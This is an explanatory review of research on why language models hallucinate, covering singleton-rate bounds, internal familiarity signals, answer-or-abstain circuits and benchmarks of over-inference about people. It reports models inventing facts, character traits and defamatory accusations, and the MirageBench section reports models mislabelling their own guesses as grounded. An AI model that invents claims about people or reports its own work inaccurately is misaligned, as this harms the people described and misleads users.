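On May 11, 2025, researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist in their group. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a mathematical theory of why a model that lacks a fact makes one up. The tests on biographies and trivia left that question open.

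The theory is mainly about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, so a model can learn it from examples and rarely misspells a word. But nothing about Kalai's name or career indicates his birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess, and will be right about one time in 365. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to working out a pet's birthday from its photo.

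### Estimating what the training text left out

A model has to guess more often when more birthdays are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a quantity from the number of items that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of people whose birthday is stated exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of birthday statements. This is the chance that a birthday statement picked at random is the only one for that person, so that removing it would leave the birthday out of the training text entirely. The singleton rate is also a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement from the same sources will give a birthday that isn't in the training text.

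Suppose the training text gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's six times each, for a total of 5,000 statements. The singleton rate is 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. If users ask about people as often as text of this kind tends to mention them, about 4% of their questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. If the model guesses, it will get nearly all of those wrong.

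Kalai and colleagues summarize their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training. The theorem is based on the share of statements, not people, so this summary is easy to misread. In the example, 20% of the people have a birthday that appears once, but the singleton rate is only 4%. It would still be only 11% if the other 800 birthdays appeared just twice each.

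The model can still get those 200 birthdays right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) restates the theory, and its supplement describes an ideal model whose error rate is close to the theoretical minimum. This model remembers every birthday it has seen, even once, and errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw. The 200 birthdays only help to estimate how many questions will be about those people. Real models do worse because they also forget facts they have seen.

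### From ignorance to error

Kalai and colleagues show why a pretrained model that doesn't know a date tends not to say so, although it could. They compare producing valid answers with recognizing them, and prove that a model that is bad at recognizing valid answers must also produce many wrong ones.

Their proof uses an imaginary exam. Half of the items are valid, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", and half are errors picked at random, such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". A simple rule accepts an item if the language model gives it a probability above a threshold and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, so for birthdays it is 1/364.

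Suppose a model has never seen Kalai's birthday and gives every date of the year the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one. Since true statements make up half of the exam, the rule gets half of the exam wrong.

The training text contained nothing about Kalai's birthday, so for the purposes of the proof, the date might as well have been drawn at random after training ended. The model's expected score on these items is therefore still 50%, whichever dates it favors.

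The theorem then implies that a model's share of wrong answers is at least about twice its error rate on the exam. For an error rate of 50%, that minimum is about 100%, which is consistent with 364 of the 365 possible answers being wrong.

The theorem subtracts a term for miscalibration from its minimum error rate. Here, a model is calibrated if the answers it gives high probability appear in the training text about as often as the model produces them. A model that always said "I don't know" would be badly miscalibrated, because the text is full of dates. Pretraining tends to remove such mismatches, because it optimizes the model's predictions. If a model gives its likely answers too much or too little probability overall, correcting this improves those predictions. So the model learns to produce dates about as often as they appear in the text, including for people whose dates it hasn't learned.

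### The bound and its conditions

For arbitrary facts, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. The third term accounts for chance in which statements ended up in the training text, and it is very large when N is small. The table gives the minimum error rates for a perfectly calibrated model.

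| Birthday statements (N) | Deduction for chance | Guaranteed error rate if s is 4% | Guaranteed error rate if s is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 122 points | None | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | None | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 2.0% | 18.0% |

The formula therefore guarantees nothing for the 1,000 people. The 4% estimate is still reasonable, but the formula would guarantee it only for a much larger collection with the same proportions.

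The bound also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. The last assumption is unrealistic for private people. Users ask chatbots about landlords and job applicants, whom published text hardly mentions, so the error rate on such questions could be much higher than the singleton rate.

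The result builds on an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't include questions or "I don't know" answers. One of their examples begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A program that predicts text well should assign a high probability to sentences like this, because people write them all the time. But if a program makes one up, it is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if half of such statements appear only once, about half of the ones a calibrated model generates would be wrong.

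Collecting more text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text.

### Whether a model can avoid these errors

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, and although it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, that miscalibration would not harm users.

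Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent these errors. For a given question, the ideal model in the supplement outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text, whether or not the answer appeared there. A useful model has to give that response when it lacks the fact, and it can learn to do so only in post-training.

DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training, and the researchers had invited it not to answer. Its three wrong dates therefore illustrate an arbitrary fact well, but they don't directly confirm a theorem about pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues separately argue that such guessing survives post-training because most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know".

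Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They imagine listing all possible models and all possible questions, then choosing the correct answer to the first question so that the first model gets it wrong, the answer to the second so that the second model gets it wrong, and so on, until every model has failed on at least one question. But the proof counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable is therefore mostly about how to define it. The proof also doesn't show how often a model would fail on questions that people actually ask, so it does little to predict what a chatbot will say about a little-known person, such as a choir's treasurer.

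Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model can't avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration, because any model that produces statements it hasn't seen will very probably produce false ones. Nearly all its guesses will be false if it spreads them over many unseen statements, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no way of picking the true ones. On this account, a model is completely protected only if it never produces a statement it hasn't seen.

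Das and Srivastava assume in their proof that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They experimented with very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and say it is unclear whether the same relationship holds for modern language models.

### Tests and rival explanations

In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) described his work with Kalai as entirely theoretical. Miao and Kearns (2025) report the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

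Miao and Kearns then trained four language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Depending on the training set, between 15.5% and 99.8% of the biographies appeared only once. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. The relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to predict error rates. The models were versions of T5 and GPT-2, which are tiny by present standards, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

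In one of these models, repeating 5% of the training biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%, without making the model less accurate when asked for particular facts. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucinations more common, though early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about some facts, so that it generates those instead of uncertain ones. This would probably do little for the treasurer, because a model asked about her by name can't switch to someone better covered in its training data.

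Other researchers have found causes of error besides missing facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory will accept many false statements as true even if it saw every true one in training. Kalai and Vempala had already allowed that limited capacity might be why models invent references. Their theorem gives no reason for models to do this, since published articles usually appear in many places.

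Hu and colleagues, who found that models confused pairs of scientists despite knowing the decisive facts, also tested everyday reasoning. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Although the models had all the information they needed to work out that the car has to be there, many recommended walking, because people usually walk such short distances. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

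### Whether the theory covers character

The bound doesn't apply to character judgments. A question like "Is she honest?" has only one wrong answer, so W is 1 and the second term subtracts 200 percentage points, which leaves no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for questions with few possible answers, but they use it for models too simple for their task, which is a different problem from missing evidence.

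Unlike birthdays, traits also have patterns. Kalai and Vempala leave a similar case out of their theory, people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and correctly predict a lunch it had never read about. But the model would be predicting from what it had read about that person, whereas a stereotype about treasurers comes from text about other people.

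The closest theory for facts that follow patterns comes from research on scientific discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In chemistry, for example, known materials make some untested formulas more plausible than others. If each plausible statement a model produces has probability p of being true, the model makes p ÷ (1 − p) discoveries for every hallucination. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when more facts appeared only once in their training data. A model's guesses about unfamiliar facts can therefore be correct as well as wrong when the subject has enough structure.

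The same arithmetic can apply to traits, though this is an inference that none of these researchers tested. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of choir treasurers are honest. A model that calls every unknown treasurer honest would be right 80% of the time, whereas a model that guesses birthdays would be right once in 365 tries. A theory that counts only false statements would therefore miss most of the problem, because even the model's correct judgments would be made without evidence about the individual treasurer.

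If this is right, invented traits should usually look more plausible than invented dates. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so anyone who asked it twice would have known something was wrong. A model that describes a little-known treasurer by what is typical of treasurers could call her "dedicated" every time, and a user might mistake the consistency for knowledge. The typical answer can also be an accusation. ChatGPT's false story that Mark Walters was a treasurer who embezzled money may have been an example.

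One of the simpler defenses against hallucination is to ask a model the same question twice and have it decline if the answers disagree. In their Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on factual questions, and it reduced errors in all four. The method would catch many invented birthdays but could miss an invented trait if the model gave the same one both times. A researcher could test this by asking a model ten times for the birthdays and characters of the same little-known people and comparing how often the answers agree.

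## How a model decides whether it knows a name

If a chatbot replies that it has no information about a choir's treasurer, the model must have processed her name differently from a celebrity's. Researchers have found internal signals in several models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But familiarity with a name doesn't reliably indicate that the model has learned the fact a user wants.

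A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through dozens of layers. Researchers use a second program to break these lists down into features, recurring patterns that tend to appear with one kind of content, such as text about basketball. They name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, so the name is their interpretation.

A feature might accompany an answer without affecting it. To check, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. This is called intervening, or steering.

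### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it chose pickleball. The name was unfamiliar, but a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When the model was acting as a chatbot and they asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

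Two groups of features had opposing effects on the chatbot's reply. One group, activated by the word "sport", made the name of a sport more likely. The other, which the researchers called "can't answer" features, made an apology more likely and had the stronger effect, so the chatbot apologized. The "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user addressed the chatbot, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

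When the question was about Michael Jordan, his name activated "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". So this model seems to decline by default unless something familiar overrides the default.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical".

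The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's fame apparently led the model to answer when it should have declined.

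This is good evidence about a few prompts in one model, but it leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. The researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features also failed to make the model decline the Jordan question, although a simple version of the account predicts that it would. The researchers also chose to present cases where their method gave a clear picture.

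### Known and unknown names in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only for one class. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, one feature responded to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*.

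Ferrando and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma 2 model on 100 questions about unknown things. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse to answer nearly all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama.

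The "unknown" signal also seems to interfere with recall. When a model answers a question about a person, its later layers copy facts from the position of the name to the position of the answer. Strengthening the signal made those layers copy less information from the name's position, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, but the features also affected refusals in the chatbot version. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to use an existing signal as a reason to decline. The researchers counted only refusals that cited missing information, so their experiment doesn't show how a chatbot might decline, for privacy reasons, to call the treasurer dishonest.

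Asking a model directly whether it knows someone is less reliable. The smaller Gemma 2 leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown names. Newer models still make this mistake. In Wang and Song's experiment with celebrities' names, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognize 14–20% of the synthetic names used for comparison.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model, with questions of the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Some names belonged to famous people, some to obscure real people, and some were invented. Brzezinka measured the models' internal activity before they answered. In random pairs of one famous and one invented name, the measure ranked the famous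 name as more familiar at least 95% of the time. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well.

Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. The smallest model was fully correct about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. To be fully correct about an athlete, a model had to get all five of its answers right, and some answers failed because a length limit cut them off. The small models mostly identified the athletes correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship for Lewandowski, a footballer who never won one. This shows that a model can identify someone correctly and still invent flattering details, though a sports title is not a character judgment.

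A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered twelve models, of which only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. Strengthening its familiarity signal reduced refusals about unfamiliar names from 73% to zero, and weakening it raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%. The other models could also tell real names from invented ones internally, but they hadn't learned to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar division in a larger group of models. Some often declined when a name was little known, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography.

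An unfamiliar name may therefore protect the treasurer from invented judgments in one chatbot and give her no protection in another.

### The person most at risk

These findings suggest that models that decline by default are most likely to make up a judgment about someone whose name is familiar but whose conduct nobody has recorded. Suppose a county councillor appears in hundreds of reports of votes and meetings that don't bear on her honesty. Her name might suppress the default refusal, and the model would then have to answer "Is she honest?" from its associations with politicians. The model might still decline to answer the same question about the treasurer if the treasurer's name is unfamiliar.

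Nobody has tested this prediction on character judgments. Karpathy's case is the closest example, but it concerned a paper rather than a person's character. ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters also fits the prediction, though nobody has examined what happened inside the model when it produced the accusation.

Studies of factual errors give the prediction some indirect support. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answered a question with the wrong name, that name was more popular than the right one about 40–70% of the time. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film might name a more famous director. In 20–40% of the errors, the wrong name appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right one did. Crediting Karpathy with a paper he didn't write was a similar mistake, since the paper was famous and closely associated with his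 field.

Such errors may also be hard to detect by examining the model's internal processes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish between false answers that come from learned associations and those with no basis in what the model learned. They found that the model produces the first kind through internal processes similar to those it uses to recall a true fact. If this also holds for judgments of character, and the model invents one about the councillor from its associations with politicians, a program that monitors these processes might classify it as knowledge.

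The prediction is about less famous people, whose names appear often enough to seem familiar while the relevant facts are missing. It therefore doesn't conflict with the lower error rates that Hu and colleagues found when a question involved a very famous scientist.

The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen is harder to explain. He had no public role, yet ChatGPT accused him of murder. The version he used may have had only a weak default tendency to refuse, or parts of his name may have seemed familiar. Most names are made of common parts, so even the treasurer's name might activate the familiarity signal by mistake, especially if she shares it with someone well known. A researcher could test the prediction by asking a model about the honesty of obscure people, moderately known people and people whose honesty is well documented, while measuring the familiarity signal. If the prediction is right, unsupported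 judgments should be most common for the moderately known people, and weakening the signal should reduce them.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

A question can also be unanswerable when no name is involved. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a score, and a higher score makes that token more likely. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Unsure". They treated all other tokens as beginning an answer and defined a margin:

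margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

If the margin is zero or above, the model leans toward answering. Suppose the highest-scoring answering token after "Is she honest?" is "Yes" at 14.0, and the highest-scoring abstaining token is "Unfortunately" at 12.5. The margin is then 1.5, which makes "Yes" about 4.5 times as likely as "Unfortunately" under ordinary sampling.

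The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. It might work less well for character judgments, because it classifies a reply by its first word. "I can't be certain, but she seems evasive" counts as abstaining because it starts with "I", even though it makes a harmful judgment. A careful reply like "Based on the two notices, there is no way to tell" counts as answering because it starts with "Based".

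Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The table gives averages across the ten models, with the margin used to decide whether a model answered.

| Type of question | Why some have no answer | Unanswerable, but answered | Answerable, but declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | They concern unsolved problems or future events. | 33% | 24% |
| Questions about a passage | The passage doesn't contain the answer. | 39% | 22% |
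| Questions that combine several documents | One of the documents is missing. | 10% | 42% |

Overall, the models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If the chatbot searches the web and finds the treasurer's two notices, her case is most like the second row, where the models gave unsupported answers most often. But none of the collections is about people's character. One of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues describe is also debatable. A passage reported that many of the Labour Party's key figures had lost their seats, and the question asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. The model replied that Labour's had not returned, which was counted as a failure to abstain although it corrects the question.

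### A late correction

The margin is a sum of contributions from hundreds of components, so researchers can identify which ones raise or lower it. Some components move information between words, and others process it at each position. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each of the most promising components. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing every dial toward "on" and then toward "off". The components whose dials resisted the push made up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, about 5% of all components in a typical model.

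Components that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favored abstaining. The push toward answering built up over the first 80% of a model's layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. This push then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered an unanswerable question, the push kept rising for longer, and the correction came too late or was too small.

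As expected, strengthening the answering components up to threefold reduced the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 21%. Strengthening the abstaining components over the same range likewise reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%. Each change also made the opposite mistake more common. At extreme strengths, the answering components nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but the abstaining components never came close to eliminating unsupported answers.

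The circuit is more complicated than an accelerator and a brake. Switching off the answering components should have made the models decline more, but they went from declining to answering on 31.7% of the questions and from answering to declining on only 3.4%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A component's label depends on which kind of question it contributes to more, so an "abstaining" component can raise the margin on both kinds.

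Nguyen and colleagues still found a practical use for the circuit. They trained a small program to read its activity and decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the share of answerable questions that the models declined fell from 32% to 13%. The program also helped on two collections it hadn't seen and, after the researchers trained new versions, on two larger models. The average gain over all these tests was 6.9 percentage points. A similar program that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit barely helped. An existing detector that reads much more of a model's internal activity came close, with about 79% of decisions correct.

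The gain was much larger for general questions (from 71% to 92%) than for questions about a passage (from 67% to 75%). General questions about the future or unsolved problems may be easy to recognize from their wording. But "Is she honest?" is worded the same whether "she" is the treasurer or someone whose honesty a court has examined in detail, so a program like this would have to learn from the evidence rather than the question.

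All these experiments used fairly small models. Most had public parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internals to intervene in it. The strongest commercial models may have better or different refusal mechanisms.

### Wrong answers when the right one is detectable

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions, such as where someone was born, and looked for the first token of the right answer in the models' middle layers. When a model chose the wrong first token, they could detect the right one in 23–42% of cases, depending on the model and the detection method. Some of these detections were probably due to chance, because a method trained on random answers flagged 10–15% of cases.

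Ruscio and Thompson then raised the internal support for the right first token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The models chose that token in 83–92% of the failures, but got the whole answer right in only 30–38%. For instance, a model might produce the right first name but the wrong surname. The intervention worked at least as well when the right answer hadn't been detectable. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model had known the answer, because the researchers were supplying it.

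In 67–82% of the failures, the model's average internal state across all the questions already favored the wrong token over the right one. This preference was linked to how often tokens appear in text, with common tokens having an advantage. But removing the part of the internal state associated with frequency corrected only 2–5% of the failures.

This kind of error is more likely to affect someone like Karpathy, whose real papers a model may have read about, than the treasurer. Better methods of retrieving what a model has learned might recover the title of a paper he wrote, but not a judgment of the treasurer's honesty, because her two notices didn't contain one.

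## What models add to three facts about a person

If a model has learned and found nothing relevant to the treasurer's honesty, it can only base a judgment on the little it has. Sun and colleagues sort claims about people into grounded, reasonable, stereotype and fabricated. They built a test, MirageBench, to measure how much models add when they have just three facts about someone.

The test uses 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, personality and living situation, but the model sees only three casual remarks. Alex Chen, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The model then acts as the person's assistant in six tasks. It chooses a $100 birthday gift, writes a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, suggests what stresses the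 person most, writes a letter of recommendation, and describes the person's home.

Twelve models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did these tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the answers. It split them into 143,616 claims and classified each one using only the three remarks, counting stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference.

### Five claims from a letter of recommendation

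The treasurer's two notices also contain about three facts: her post, her election and the raffle. Suppose she asks a chatbot for a letter of recommendation, and it makes these five claims.

| Claim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She ran the raffle at the summer concert." | Grounded | A notice reports it. |
| "She is willing to help at events." | Reasonable | It takes one step from the raffle. |
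| "She is careful with details." | Stereotype | It describes treasurers in general. |
| "She rescued the choir's finances after a difficult year." | Fabricated | Neither notice mentions a difficult year or a rescue. |
| "She brings people together." | Stereotype or fabricated | It depends on whether the judge thinks of singers as sociable. |

The last claim is hard to classify, but it counts as over-inference either way, so the letter's over-inference rate is three out of five, or 60%.

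A human annotator who labeled 400 of the real claims, without seeing the judge's labels, had the same difficulty. The annotator and the judge chose the same class for 89.8% of the claims, and 13 of their 41 disagreements were between stereotype and fabricated. They agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95.0% of the time, and the annotator was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.863 for the four classes and 0.900 for over-inference. This is good support for the judge, but it comes from only one person.

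### How much the models added

The models over-inferred between 35.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 48.7% (Qwen3-8B) of their claims, with an average of 41.6%. About a quarter of the claims restated what the person had revealed. The over-inference rate varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
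| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend plan | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, slightly more than the 57.8% in the full results.

On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were fabricated and only 10.5% were stereotypes, which complicates the idea that a model would describe the treasurer as a typical treasurer. But what a model invents may depend on the kind of document as much as on the kind of person. Models wrote letters saying that people who had mentioned only their hobbies and pets had "demonstrated exceptional leadership", because letters of recommendation usually contain such praise. If the document has this effect, a model will tend to invent virtues when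 it writes a reference for the treasurer and may tend to invent problems when it writes a background check, though MirageBench included no task like a background check.

Stereotypes still affect how much the models over-infer. Fifty of the people fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and fifty defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The models over-inferred in 44.8% of their claims about the first group and 37.0% about the second, and the rate was higher for the first group in all 12 models. For the remaining fifty, who had no clear relation to a stereotype, the rate was 43.9%. About two thirds of the gap between the first two groups came from the models making fewer stereotyped claims about the second. Unusual facts apparently make a stereotype harder to apply, but they may also just give a model more to write about.

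The treasurer's notices offer no such protection, because an elected volunteer who runs the raffle fits what people expect of a treasurer. Even an explicit correction doesn't always work. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports that models guess users' demographic groups from stereotypical cues, and for some groups keep that guess even when users identify themselves differently.

### Tasks that ask for invention

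When deciding whether a claim was fabricated, the judge ignored whether the task required it. Even "The user is planning a weekend trip" counted as fabricated in reply to a request for a weekend plan. This may seem unfair, because a user who asks a chatbot to imagine their home wants a guess, and the instructions told the models to be "specific and personalized". Sun and colleagues defend the rule because a chatbot has no special access to what users intend, but they accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

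The objection largely succeeds for descriptions of the home, where the 57.8% is poor evidence of how a model would answer a serious question. It is weaker for the gift, since a model could recommend climbing equipment to a climber, yet 27.0% of the claims went beyond the evidence. It is weakest for the letter of recommendation, because the employer who reads the letter doesn't know that the leadership is made up, even if the user does.

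The wording of the request matters a lot. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three remarks, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may not mean the same as over-inference, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference from 41.6%. So a model might answer "What do these notices show about her character?" carefully, then write a page of unsupported claims when a letting agent asks for a short profile of her.

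### Models' reports on their own guesses

After each task, the models sorted the claims in their own answers into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge classed 48.7% of them that way, the highest share of any model. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as over-inference, more than any other model, and the judge put its rate at 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

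This result is striking but tentative. Twelve models are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent because several come from the same companies. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero correlation. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini also have a large influence on the result. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.33.

Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more strictly than others, so a low self-reported rate of guessing may reflect lenient labeling. For most models, the labels were still fairly good at identifying which of the model's answers had the most over-inference. A letting agency could therefore use a model's labels to find the weakest parts of a profile, but it shouldn't choose a model because that model reports few guesses.

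Guesses can also accumulate when a chatbot keeps notes on someone. In a small trial with two invented people, GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation, and it removed almost none. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth isn't surprising. But GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its notes on one person even after they described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

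### From invented users to the treasurer

MirageBench is about users, whereas the treasurer is someone a user asks about. Models might invent less about her because of their training on questions about private individuals. But a user can correct a false claim about their own apartment, while the treasurer will rarely get the chance to correct one about herself.

The people in MirageBench are also fictional, a weakness shared by most tests of personalization. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that it remains unclear how well personalized systems work for real users. MirageBench also counts claims about someone's furniture the same way as claims about their character, so its rates don't measure how often models invent traits. Other researchers have studied traits directly, though usually with more evidence than two notices.

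### Personality from videos and interviews

In *Perception or Prejudice?*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 1,104 video clips, each showing one person talking for about 15 seconds. The models rated each speaker from 1 to 5 on the Big Five personality traits, which include conscientiousness and agreeableness. A rating counted as correct if it matched the impression of a crowd of human viewers. The models also answered about five multiple-choice questions per clip on the behavior behind those impressions, such as when a revealing change of expression occurred.

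Among the clips where a model rated most of the traits correctly, it answered fewer than half of the questions about behavior correctly on 51.3%, averaged over the 27 models. Kang and colleagues call these ratings ungrounded. The share of ungrounded ratings ranged from 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and averaged about 14.5% for the three strongest models.

Kang and colleagues also call this failure "prejudice", which goes too far. People can rightly find a speaker friendly without remembering exactly when she smiled, and the models did worst on questions about where in the picture something happened. The crowd's impressions may also have been stereotypes, in which case a model could score well by reproducing them. The experiment does show that a model can give the expected rating even when it can't identify the behavior that would justify it.

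Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had models rate the personalities of 555 American adults from interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. They then compared the ratings with the adults' own answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation was 0.27, for whether someone "tends to be lazy", which means the model's ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's answers. Newer models might do better than the three main ones tested, which are now old, and a short questionnaire is an imperfect measure of personality.

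The ratings were nevertheless very consistent. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times, agreement between the runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is some evidence that asking a model the same question twice would often fail to expose an invented trait, even though it can expose an invented birthday.

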